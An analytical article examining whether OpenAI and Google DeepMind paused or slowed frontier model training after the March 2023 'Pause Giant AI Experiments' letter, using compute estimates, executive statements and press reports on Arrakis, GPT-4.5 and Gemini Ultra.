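# Did AI developers slow training after the March 2023 pause letter?

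## What did the letter ask for, and what would count as slowing down?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, a text-producing AI model that OpenAI had released that month. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and was signed by researchers, executives and public figures. Most newspapers reported it on 29 March.

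The letter came out while AI companies were competing to release products. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI and was using its AI in the Bing search engine, and Google had rushed out a rival chatbot called Bard. None of the large developers announced a pause in reply to the letter. This doesn't show that none of them slowed down, because a company can slow down without announcing it. A company can also slow down for reasons unrelated to the letter. Telling these cases apart takes a close reading of what the letter asked for and some knowledge of how companies train large models.

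### The request

The signatories addressed "all AI labs". On 31 March, *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) narrowed this to a "very small pool of actors" with the means to train models above the level of GPT-4. These actors were to stop training such models immediately, which covers runs already under way as well as new ones. A six-month pause starting on the letter's date would have ended on 22 September 2023.

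The signatories wanted the pause to be public, verifiable by outsiders, and to include "all key actors", whom they did not name. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. A single company that quietly paused training would therefore have done only part of what the signatories wanted.

Under the proposed pause, companies could still sell their existing systems, train smaller models and do other AI research. The signatories wanted them to make existing systems more accurate, more secure against misuse and easier to interpret. They did not ask anyone to stop buying chips or building data centres, so a company could have complied fully while spending the six months assembling equipment for a bigger training run in October.

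The signatories based part of their case on a statement by OpenAI that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the computation used to create new models grew. The signatories said that point had come. But a limit on growth is milder than a halt because it still allows moderately larger training runs, so a developer could have followed OpenAI's suggestion without halting as the letter asked.

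Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated material, auditing, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption. The institute conceded in its FAQ that this would take longer than six months. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for legislators that the institute published on 12 April, described the pause as lasting until laboratories had the protocols in place, which could have meant years. Only the six-month version sets an end date that can be used to check whether developers complied.

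### Who signed

Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company within months, and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion. The institute's list of prominent signatories also includes three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London (Victoria Krakovna, who had co-founded the institute, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar). The letter had 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023 and has since passed 31,000.

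No chief executive of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta signed. The name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefly appeared on the list and then vanished, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. Anthony Aguirre of the institute told Pirate Wires that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*). As of 30 March, nobody from OpenAI had signed, according to Fortune (2023). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit his company to a pause, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*. Two months later, Altman signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, observed that the new text had dropped "that contentious pause business altogether".

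The DeepMind signatories held research posts and did not decide what Google trained. The long list of names is therefore good evidence that researchers were alarmed, but it doesn't reliably show what any company planned to do.

### A threshold without a number

On the day the letter became news, Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that it did not define a model's "power". Power might mean exam scores, the range of tasks a model can do, or its size, and a developer cannot measure a model's abilities before training it. That September, David Manheim (2023) complained in *What's in a Pause?* that agreeing or disagreeing with a moratorium means little until somebody supplies the details.

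The institute wrote in its FAQ that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is, and that a pause could therefore apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure.

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training and in 2023 by far the largest, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right prediction more likely next time. Later stages refine the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. A training run is the whole continuous computation that turns data into a model, and it often lasts months. No single chip could finish a run in a reasonable time, so developers link thousands of chips into a cluster that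 works on one model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, such as additions and multiplications, and is measured in FLOP.

Outsiders have two standard ways of estimating that total, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, sets out in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The simpler one needs only the size of the model and the amount of text:

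training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP, because at every layer the program must calculate both how to adjust the parameters and what error to pass back to the layer before.

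GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, makes a convenient example because the company published both numbers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) it reported 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives nearly the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³, in its table of models. The table also shows why parameter counts alone are a misleading measure of compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as its earlier model Gopher, but DeepMind trained it on about four times as much text, so the two runs used nearly equal compute.

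For GPT-4 the formula is no help, since OpenAI disclosed neither number. The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Using this method, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

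| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 5.6 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |

The institute used an early version of this estimate. A chart in its April brief, with figures by Epoch AI's Ben Cottier, estimated that GPT-4 took about 7,000 per cent more compute than GPT-3 and about 700 per cent more than the next largest known model. A threshold set at GPT-4 was therefore well above every other model that outsiders knew of in the spring of 2023.

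About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a sensible working reading of the threshold, and "GPT-4 scale" is a fair short name for it, but neither is precise. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" entry, one based on second-hand reports about hardware and duration. The 90 per cent interval for such entries extends by a factor of 31 in either direction, which here gives a range from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, too wide to serve as a threshold. The true uncertainty about compute is probably smaller, because the label reflects the least certain of several recorded quantities, and Epoch AI's separate list of the largest models marks the same figure only as "low-precision". Still, it is arguable whether a run within a factor of two or three of the threshold falls above or below it. Only OpenAI knew the exact figure, so Google or Anthropic would have had to guess if they had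 wanted to stay below it.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of what the signatories feared. Better algorithms let a developer get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a company could overtake GPT-4 with a smaller run, which the letter would allow if its limit is read as a limit on compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, with other measures alongside it. A first filter is roughly enough for deciding who trained what in 2023. A developer can also calculate compute before a run begins, and American and European regulators later wrote compute thresholds into their reporting rules.

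The hardware formula also gives the number of chips needed for a breach. An H100, Nvidia's main AI training chip of 2023, has a rated peak of around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a run at GPT-4 scale takes roughly 600,000 chip-days. Ten thousand H100s would finish in two months. About 3,300 running continuously from 22 March would reach GPT-4 scale by 22 September.

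### Compliance, slowdown, effect

Whether developers "slowed down" after the letter is really several questions, and people who argue about it often answer different ones.

Compliance means that no training run above GPT-4 scale took place during the six months. One such run by an important developer would mean that the industry as a whole did not comply. A single company with no large run planned for those months complied without changing anything. The signatories' demand for a public pause matters because it distinguishes a company that held back from one that was merely between runs.

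A company slowed down if its work went slower than it had planned, whether because of late chips, a merger, a failed experiment or caution. Slowing is hard to measure because plans are private and engineers' schedules slip anyway. It also differs from complying with the letter. If a company had planned to start an enormous run in May and started it in August instead, it would have slowed down but not complied. A company that never intended to begin before the winter would have complied without changing its plans.

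A slowdown counts as an effect of the letter only if the letter was the reason for it. A delay that began after 22 March is not enough to show this, because other events in the industry that spring could also have caused it. A convincing case would show that a developer changed an existing plan after the letter and that the people with authority over the decision gave the letter as their reason, preferably at the time and when they had nothing to gain from saying so. This test does not cover the letter's influence on politicians or public opinion, which it may well have had without slowing training.

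### Why release dates mislead

Model releases between March and September 2023 are a poor test of whether developers slowed training, because a release comes at the end of a long sequence of decisions.

A six-month pause on training need not delay a release, as GPT-4 shows. OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong told WIRED that the company had spent more than six months on safety and alignment work after training the model (*In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*). OpenAI announced GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, so training must have ended by about mid-September 2022. If the institute had published its letter then, OpenAI could have trained nothing larger for the six months the letter asked for and still released GPT-4 on the same day.

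Preparing for a run adds more time. A developer has to order chips months ahead, wait for delivery, find a building with enough electricity, link the chips together and get the cluster working reliably. Meanwhile, its researchers collect data and test their design on smaller models. The run itself then takes months. Well over a year can easily pass between ordering the chips and launching a product.

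A model released in July 2023 mostly reflects choices made in 2022, so a lack of releases that summer would not have shown that developers were holding back. The choices companies made during the six months are reflected in models from late 2023 and 2024. Whether a company complied depends on when its training runs started and ended. Chip orders also help show whether it slowed down, since a company that expects to train less has little reason to buy more chips, though an order already placed may reflect only what managers believed the previous autumn.

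### What the evidence can prove

The signatories wanted a verifiable pause but proposed no way to verify one, as Kahn and the WIRED report both immediately pointed out. No inspector visited a data centre, so the answer depends on four kinds of evidence, some better than others.

Technical reports, in which developers describe finished models, come first. A good one gives the number of parameters and training tokens, the hardware, and sometimes the training dates. Those details allow a fairly precise estimate of training compute; Epoch AI treats its most reliable estimates as accurate to within a factor of three in either direction. Developers also have little reason to invent a training run. But they leave out details they want to keep from competitors, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and they rarely explain why work on a model began when it did.

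Companies' public statements are the next kind of evidence. For judging compliance, an executive's announcement that a model is in training is close to proof. Denials need a more careful, literal reading. An early draft of the letter asked for a pause on systems "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". OpenAI replied that it was not training GPT-5, and the final text omits the phrase. That denial applied only to a model by that name, so it did not rule out other runs above GPT-4 scale. The episode is also a reason for caution about what outsiders know, since the letter's drafters were mistaken about the most important run they had in mind.

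Press reports from insiders are less reliable on basic facts, because the sources are often anonymous, may know only one team's work and may have a grievance. They are more useful than official statements in one respect, because they are often the only way to learn what a company had planned and why the plan changed. The tests of slowdown and effect depend on these reports much more than the test of compliance does.

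Outside estimates are the weakest evidence. They can show that a released model probably took more compute than GPT-4, but not when it was trained or what anyone intended. When developers disclose too little for either formula, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. In trials on models of known size, those inferences were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates also cover only models that somebody has announced. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) acknowledge in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that laboratories may build large models and keep them secret, and that nobody outside knows how many such models exist. A single documented run can therefore disprove compliance across the industry, but proving compliance would require reliable knowledge of every cluster with a few thousand modern chips.

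## Did OpenAI hold back a successor to GPT-4?

OpenAI is the natural company to check first because it had trained GPT-4. Sam Altman said publicly three times between April and June 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, which appeared to be what the signatories wanted. In the same months, though, OpenAI abandoned a large model called Arrakis and began preparing a bigger one called Orion, which it released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Whether OpenAI complied, and whether it slowed down, depends on the timing of those two projects relative to Altman's statements.

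### Three denials

On 13 April, three weeks after the letter's date, Altman spoke by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about the letter, Altman objected that an early draft had described GPT-5 as already in training. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023).

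The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) pointed out that Altman's statement contradicted the bank Morgan Stanley, which in February had inferred from Nvidia's sales of graphics cards that OpenAI had begun training GPT-5. Sales figures can show that someone is building a cluster, but not which model will run on it. Later statements by OpenAI staff about their schedule support Altman.

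Altman was most precise on 16 May, when he testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would pause further development for six months or longer. In the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman's reply includes "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5," followed immediately by "We don't have plans to do it in the next 6 months." That period ran to mid-November, so his statement covered the rest of the six-month pause the letter requested and about eight weeks more.

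When Hawley pressed him, Altman clarified that he was describing a schedule. He said OpenAI had found nothing worrying enough to hold off: "We don't see reasons to not train a new one." He acknowledged that such a reason might emerge later.

The Decoder reported that Sam Altman discussed GPT-5 at an Economic Times event in India in early June. He said that the model needed a lot of work, including safety audits, and that OpenAI was still looking at new ideas for it and could not yet start concrete work. "We are nowhere close to it," he said.

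### How much the wording covered

All three statements refer to a model by name, and OpenAI chooses the names of its models. In April 2025 the company published a conversation among some of the people who built GPT-4.5. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, quotes a participant as saying that OpenAI treated "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". If the increment refers to compute, it roughly fits the estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4, which differ by a factor of 67. GPT-5 would then have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Supplying that within the six months would have required some 325,000 H100s running without a break, which nobody could have arranged in 2023. On this reading, Altman ruled out only a training run that was already impossible, and OpenAI could have trained a model with ten times GPT-4's compute without making his testimony false.

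That reading is probably too suspicious. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that, according to two former employees who spoke to Fortune, OpenAI originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. The model never showed the across-the-board leap that would have justified the name. The model OpenAI eventually released as GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, so the company did not keep to its own naming convention. In the spring of 2023, "GPT-5" most likely meant the next big model after GPT-4 to both Altman and the senators. If he was telling the truth, OpenAI was not doing the full Orion training run that April or May and did not intend to start it before mid-November.

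OpenAI could have been planning a GPT-5 training run, collecting data for it, testing its design on smaller models or training a different model without contradicting the denials. SiliconANGLE noted at the time that Altman had not said OpenAI was pausing work on other neural networks.

He also said that the company was building "other things on top of GPT-4", and that these raised safety issues the letter had left out. In late March, OpenAI had announced plugins, which let GPT-4 browse the internet, run code and take actions for a user. It was giving selected customers a version that could handle images and much longer texts, and over the summer it introduced a faster one. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* objected that a company can make its technology more capable without releasing a model with a higher number. The objection is fair, but it applies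 equally to the letter, since the signatories had asked only for limits on training.

Altman also said at MIT that the era of "these giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to Meyer (2023), *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*. He was talking about the number of parameters, which he thought a poor target compared with what a model can do, and holding that number steady would not have limited training compute. Meyer suspected that cost was part of the motive, since training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million, and VentureBeat too pointed to the expense of the chips. The remark was a poor forecast of OpenAI's plans. OpenAI began the GPT-4.5 project at about the time Altman was speaking, and Kahn reported that outside experts put GPT-4 at up to 1.8 trillion parameters and GPT-4.5 at up to 4 or 5 trillion.

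### Arrakis

In October 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had dropped a model called Arrakis. Engineers had started work on it in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT became a sensation, so that the company could run the chatbot more cheaply. OpenAI was also finishing negotiations over Microsoft's investment, and a success would have shown Microsoft how quickly OpenAI could produce new models.

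The savings were to come from a partly sparse design. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so it needs fewer operations than a dense model of the same size, which uses all of them. The design worked in early tests but failed in the larger model, for reasons that remain unclear. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model*, which relays more of The Information's report, training began in the spring of 2023 and the team soon saw that performance was falling short. Staff spent a month trying to fix the problems before the company's leaders ended the project. Researchers then turned to making GPT-4 respond faster.

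OpenAI was therefore probably training Arrakis, or trying to rescue it, around the time Altman told audiences that the company was not training GPT-5. His statements were still accurate, because OpenAI did not intend Arrakis to succeed GPT-4. But anyone who took them to mean that OpenAI had no large training run under way would have been misled.

Arrakis probably did not break the terms of the letter. The signatories objected only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI wanted Arrakis to match GPT-4. Arrakis probably also complied if power is measured by training compute. It was a sparse model, and for such models the formula from the previous section counts only the parameters that are active for each token, so a sparse model takes less compute to train than a dense one of the same size. But a developer who wants a model that is cheap to run may train a small one on far more text,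 spending more on training to spend less on running it, and Arrakis could have reached GPT-4's training compute that way.

OpenAI stopped work on Arrakis, a large model, within about three months of the pause letter, but people who talked to The Information said it did so because the model did not run as efficiently as the company had expected. This slowdown would be easy to count as a success for the letter if nobody had told reporters the reason. *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project* (Meyer, 2023) adds that some Microsoft executives were disappointed because they had hoped to see OpenAI produce models quickly.

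### Orion and the next cluster

In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, known inside the company as Orion, was late and very expensive. OpenAI had been working on it since launching GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the summary in Techzine's *Too little data in the world to fuel GPT-5*, and had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months. Each run brought new problems, and the results fell short of researchers' hopes. Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024. Estimates put the computing cost of a single six-month run at about half a billion dollars.

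So OpenAI was working on a successor while Altman was telling people that it was not training one. Both can be true if the work in 2023 was preparation, which is how the people who built GPT-4.5 later described it. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on a conversation with them in April 2025, quotes one of them saying, "We started this project basically two years ago or so". They knew at the time that a big new cluster was coming. According to another quotation, the work began "like a year before we even started training the run itself".

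Taken literally, these remarks imply that the project began in about April 2023 and the main run in about April 2024. Both speakers were rounding, so either date could be off by several months. Even so, the main run would have started well after 22 September 2023.

On 28 May 2024, while announcing a new safety committee of its board, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". OpenAI did not name the model, but it was probably GPT-4.5, because the date agrees with the engineers' recollection and nine months is a plausible gap between the start of so large a run and a release in February 2025.

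There is some doubt, for two reasons, that GPT-4.5 was the model OpenAI began training in the spring of 2024. OpenAI did at least two long training runs for Orion, so the one that began that spring may not have produced the model it released. Kahn also noticed that on the day GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI's technical paper described it as "not a frontier model". OpenAI deleted the phrase within hours without explanation. The phrase was probably a judgement on how the model had turned out, since by then OpenAI's own reasoning models beat it at mathematics and coding. The conclusion about 2023 holds either way, because if OpenAI had only recently begun training its next frontier model in May 2024, it was not training that model in the summer of 2023.

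Altman's June statement is harder to reconcile with the later accounts. He said that concrete work on GPT-5 could not yet begin, but the engineers remembered the project starting around April, and the Journal's sources said work had been under way since GPT-4's launch. He may have used "concrete work" to mean only the final design and the training run. He may also have been playing down a project that competitors would have liked to know about. Meyer reported that by October the company's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was publicly discussing whether GPT-5 would still make things up.

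The earlier of the two Orion runs matters more for compliance because it may fall within the six months. TechSpot, also summarising the Journal, wrote that this run went more slowly than expected, which suggested that a larger, full-scale run would take an extremely long time. The first run was therefore a trial for a bigger one. If the full-scale run was the one OpenAI announced in May 2024, the trial came before it, some time after March 2023. Arrakis fits this description fairly well. It was also a large 2023 run with a new design that disappointed when OpenAI scaled it up, and the company may well have used it both as a cheaper GPT-4 and as a test for the successor. This is conjecture, but it would explain why some insiders remembered an efficiency project and others remembered a troubled start to GPT-5.

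The dates from these accounts fit together as follows.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | OpenAI starts work on Arrakis | The Information |
| Spring 2023 | OpenAI begins training Arrakis | The Decoder |
| About April 2023 | Staff start the GPT-4.5 project | Deciphr AI |
| 13 April 2023 | Altman says OpenAI is not training GPT-5 and won't "for some time" | SiliconANGLE |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman says there are no plans to train it in the next six months | U.S. Senate |
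| Early June 2023 | Altman says OpenAI is "nowhere close" to GPT-5 | The Decoder |
| By mid-2023 | OpenAI drops Arrakis | The Information |
| 22 September 2023 | The signatories' six months end | |
| About April 2024 | Main GPT-4.5 run starts, by the engineers' rough dating | Deciphr AI |
| 28 May 2024 | OpenAI says it has recently begun training its next frontier model | OpenAI |
| 27 February 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 | Kahn |

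### Why no full-scale run began in 2023

The gap puzzled people at the time. That October, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter and sat beside Altman at the Senate hearing, discussed possible reasons for it in *What if GPT-5 didn’t meet expectations?* He dismissed a shortage of cash, since OpenAI had just raised $10 billion and could afford even a $500 million run. He thought OpenAI might have doubted that it could profit from such an expensive model. But he guessed that early tests had disappointed and that OpenAI had decided a bigger GPT-4 was not worth building. He did not consider whether OpenAI had held back in response to the letter, although as a signatory he might have been glad to find that it had.

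The later evidence counts against his guess, because OpenAI did go on to build the bigger model. It supports a simpler explanation, that the company did not yet have the machines in 2023. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that GPT-4.5 was to be "another 10x jump". Ten times GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or the output of some 33,000 H100s running for six months. Tootoonchian said that no single cluster could supply what the run needed, so his team had to spread it over several and change the software that tracked its progress. In May 2023 OpenAI was struggling to find enough GPUs, the chips on which AI models run, just to serve its customers. "We're so short on GPUs, the less people use our products, the better," Altman told the U.S. Senate. He was making a point about advertising and may have been half joking, but a company that short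 of chips does not have tens of thousands of its best ones free for half a year.

OpenAI could probably have used its existing hardware for a run two or three times the size of GPT-4. That run would have crossed the threshold, but it would have brought only a modest improvement while taking hardware away from serving paying users. A much larger cluster was on the way, so waiting was the sensible commercial choice.

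The wait was also not unusual for OpenAI. The company described GPT-3 in May 2020 and had finished training GPT-4 by about September 2022, some 28 months later. GPT-4.5 came out 29 months after that, and its training must have ended somewhat earlier, so the interval between finished models hardly changed. The compute used in OpenAI's largest training runs did grow more slowly, increasing about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 after increasing about 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Difficulties with hardware, software and data account for this slowdown, and most of them arose after the six-month pause requested in the letter would have ended.

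There is no sign that OpenAI changed its plans because of the letter. Altman complained that a draft of the letter accused OpenAI of training GPT-5 when it was not, so by his account the gap in training began before the letter was published. Around the time the letter appeared, staff were starting a project to train a model ten times larger. When Altman testified before senators who were considering whether to regulate him, he had a strong incentive to present the gap as caution. He took credit for the months OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4 before its release, but he did not claim to be holding back its successor. In June he listed several tasks that OpenAI still had to do. Only one of them, safety audits, overlapped with the signatories' demands, and he did not refer to the letter when he mentioned it.

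OpenAI probably still complied by coincidence, with no run above GPT-4 scale between 22 March and 22 September 2023, but this is less certain than Altman's testimony suggests. According to Lockwood, one of the engineers mentioned "a number of very large de-risking runs", meaning rehearsals to test whether a design will hold up before the company commits its whole cluster. The final run was to use about ten times GPT-4's compute, so a rehearsal at one-tenth of full size would have been about as big as GPT-4. The year of preparation ran from about April 2023 to about April 2024. Only its first half fell within the six months, and the new cluster may not have been ready during that time. OpenAI has not published the sizes or dates of these rehearsals, and a single one slightly above a tenth of full size that summer would have broken the pause.

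## Did Google DeepMind stop training Gemini?

Google kept training Gemini. On 10 May 2023, seven weeks into the six-month pause the letter called for, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a developers' conference that Gemini, the company's next large model, was "still in training". Google later released Gemini in several sizes, and only training the largest, Gemini Ultra, could have broken the letter's terms. It did so if Ultra was more powerful than GPT-4 and any of its training took place between 22 March and 22 September. Both are likely, although Google has not published Ultra's training compute or training dates.

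### A merger to go faster

When the letter came out, Google had two competing AI laboratories. Google Brain, part of Google Research, had trained PaLM, and DeepMind had trained Chinchilla. On 20 April, four weeks after the letter's date, Google merged them into one unit, Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became the new unit's chief executive, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became its chief scientist.

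Pichai and Hassabis both gave speed as the reason for the merger. Pichai wrote that it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", and Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described it as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that the new unit would combine their talent with Google's computing power and that they needed to work with "greater speed". He argued that they had to go faster because building capable AI safely meant solving very hard scientific and engineering problems, whereas the letter's signatories had called for a pause on safety grounds.

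The unit's first big project was to be what Pichai called "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models" (quoted in The Next Web). Multimodal models handle images, sound or video as well as text. This project was Gemini, which began before the merger. *Google DeepMind Gemini* (Thompson, 2026), a dated log of public statements about the model, records Dean's later explanation that the name is Latin for "twins" and refers to the two laboratories' language teams, which had wanted to start working together. Hassabis's note also mentions "recent months" of coordination between the laboratories' leaders. Google had therefore probably begun work on Gemini before the letter.

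### What Pichai announced in May

At the same conference Google released PaLM 2, a language model that it had already built into more than 25 products. PaLM 2 was below the letter's threshold on any reasonable reading, so Google could have trained and sold it while fully observing the pause. Epoch AI reviewed Google's releases exhaustively and did not include PaLM 2 in its list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about half the compute used to train GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the large version of PaLM 2 scored 78.4 per cent, against 86.4 per cent for GPT-4.

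In Google's (2023) summary of the speech, Pichai called Gemini the company's next-generation model. He said that it was still early, but that Gemini already showed multimodal abilities that earlier models lacked. He said Google would release it once staff had fine-tuned it and "rigorously tested" it for safety.

Pichai had already declined to commit Google to a pause, and he had no obvious reason to lie about Gemini being in training. But he didn't specify which Gemini model he meant. The first generation came in three sizes, the smallest of which, Nano, was for phones and had at most 3.25 billion parameters. Google completed the pretraining of Pro, the middle size, in "a matter of weeks" with a fraction of the resources needed for Ultra, the largest. If Pichai was referring to Pro, or to an even smaller trial model, the letter would have allowed the training Google was doing that day.

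### How much compute Ultra took

*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, describes Ultra's hardware without giving the number of chips. Google trained the model on TPUv4s, the fourth generation of its own AI chip, in groups of 4,096 called SuperPods. One data centre was not enough, so engineers connected SuperPods in several. They split the model across the chips inside each SuperPod and gave different SuperPods different training data, which reduced the amount of data that had to travel between data centres. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, told the data-centre trade publication DCD that the company had used multiple sites and multiple clusters within each, but he would not say how many.

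Google also called the run a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2. At that scale, engineers expected faulty hardware to corrupt a calculation without warning every week or two, and they built tools to find the bad chips. A run short enough to avoid the problem would hardly have justified building them, so Ultra's training probably lasted many weeks.

Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.4 times its estimate for GPT-4. It combined two methods. One calculates compute from what is known about the hardware, with guesses for what Google didn't disclose. The other infers compute from benchmark scores. In the standard form of this method, Epoch AI uses models whose compute it knows to fit a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. It then finds the compute on each curve that matches the score of the model in question, and takes the median across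 benchmarks.

Neither method is precise, and Epoch AI labels the result "low-precision". The benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5.0. If the estimate for Ultra is 2.2 times too high, the true figure is about 2.3 × 10²⁵, still just above GPT-4's. If it is five times too high, Ultra used half as much training compute as GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4 could also be too high or too low.

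The low end is hard to believe given the hardware. Outside estimates put the fleet at about 57,000 to 77,000 chips. A TPUv4 has a rated peak of 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 40 per cent utilisation the fleet would perform between 5.4 × 10²³ and 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP a day. It would match GPT-4's training compute in 29 to 39 days and reach Epoch AI's figure for Ultra in 68 to 92. Ultra could have used less compute than GPT-4 only if Google ran the fleet for about a month or less, or left much of it idle.

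On 28 August 2023, Patel and Nishball (2023) wrote in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Google was on course to exceed GPT-4's pretraining compute five times over by the end of the year, which would be about 10²⁶ FLOP. They follow the chip industry closely, but this was a forecast, and Epoch AI's later figure is half as large. Ultra is above the threshold on either figure.

### Whether Ultra performed better than GPT-4

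If "powerful" refers to what a model can do, the answer is less clear. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced that Ultra had beaten the best previous results on 30 of 32 benchmarks and was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, scoring 90.0 per cent. On its website, Google compared that score with GPT-4's 86.4 per cent, acknowledging in a footnote that the two results came from different prompting techniques.

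OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with the usual method, 5-shot, and got 86.4 per cent. In 5-shot, the tester shows the model five sample questions with answers before asking the real one. For Ultra, Google had the model reason through each question 32 separate times. Google used the most common answer if enough attempts agreed, and otherwise the answer the model gave without writing out its reasoning. This method raised Ultra's score by more than six percentage points and GPT-4's by less than one. Ultra scored 83.7 per cent with 5-shot, less than GPT-4.

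The Decoder called Google's presentation "somewhat misleading", and it was, although the technical report included both comparisons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also noticed that Ultra gained more from the elaborate method but started from a lower score. Microsoft then ran GPT-4 again with its own elaborate prompts and announced in *Steering at the Frontier* that it had set a new MMLU record. The last column below gives Microsoft's results as MSPowerUser listed them.

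| Benchmark (per cent) | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 in Google's report | GPT-4 with Microsoft's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5-shot | 83.7 | 86.4 | |
| MMLU, elaborate prompting | 90.04 | 87.29 | 90.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.4 | 92.0 | 95.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 53.2 | 52.9 | 68.42 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 74.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

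Microsoft's comparison has the same fault as Google's, because Microsoft chose prompts to suit GPT-4 and took Ultra's scores as published. GPT-4's win on HellaSwag is also doubtful. Google found that a little extra training on web pages related to the test raised Ultra's score on a slightly different version of it to 96.0 per cent, so the result depends heavily on a model's training data.

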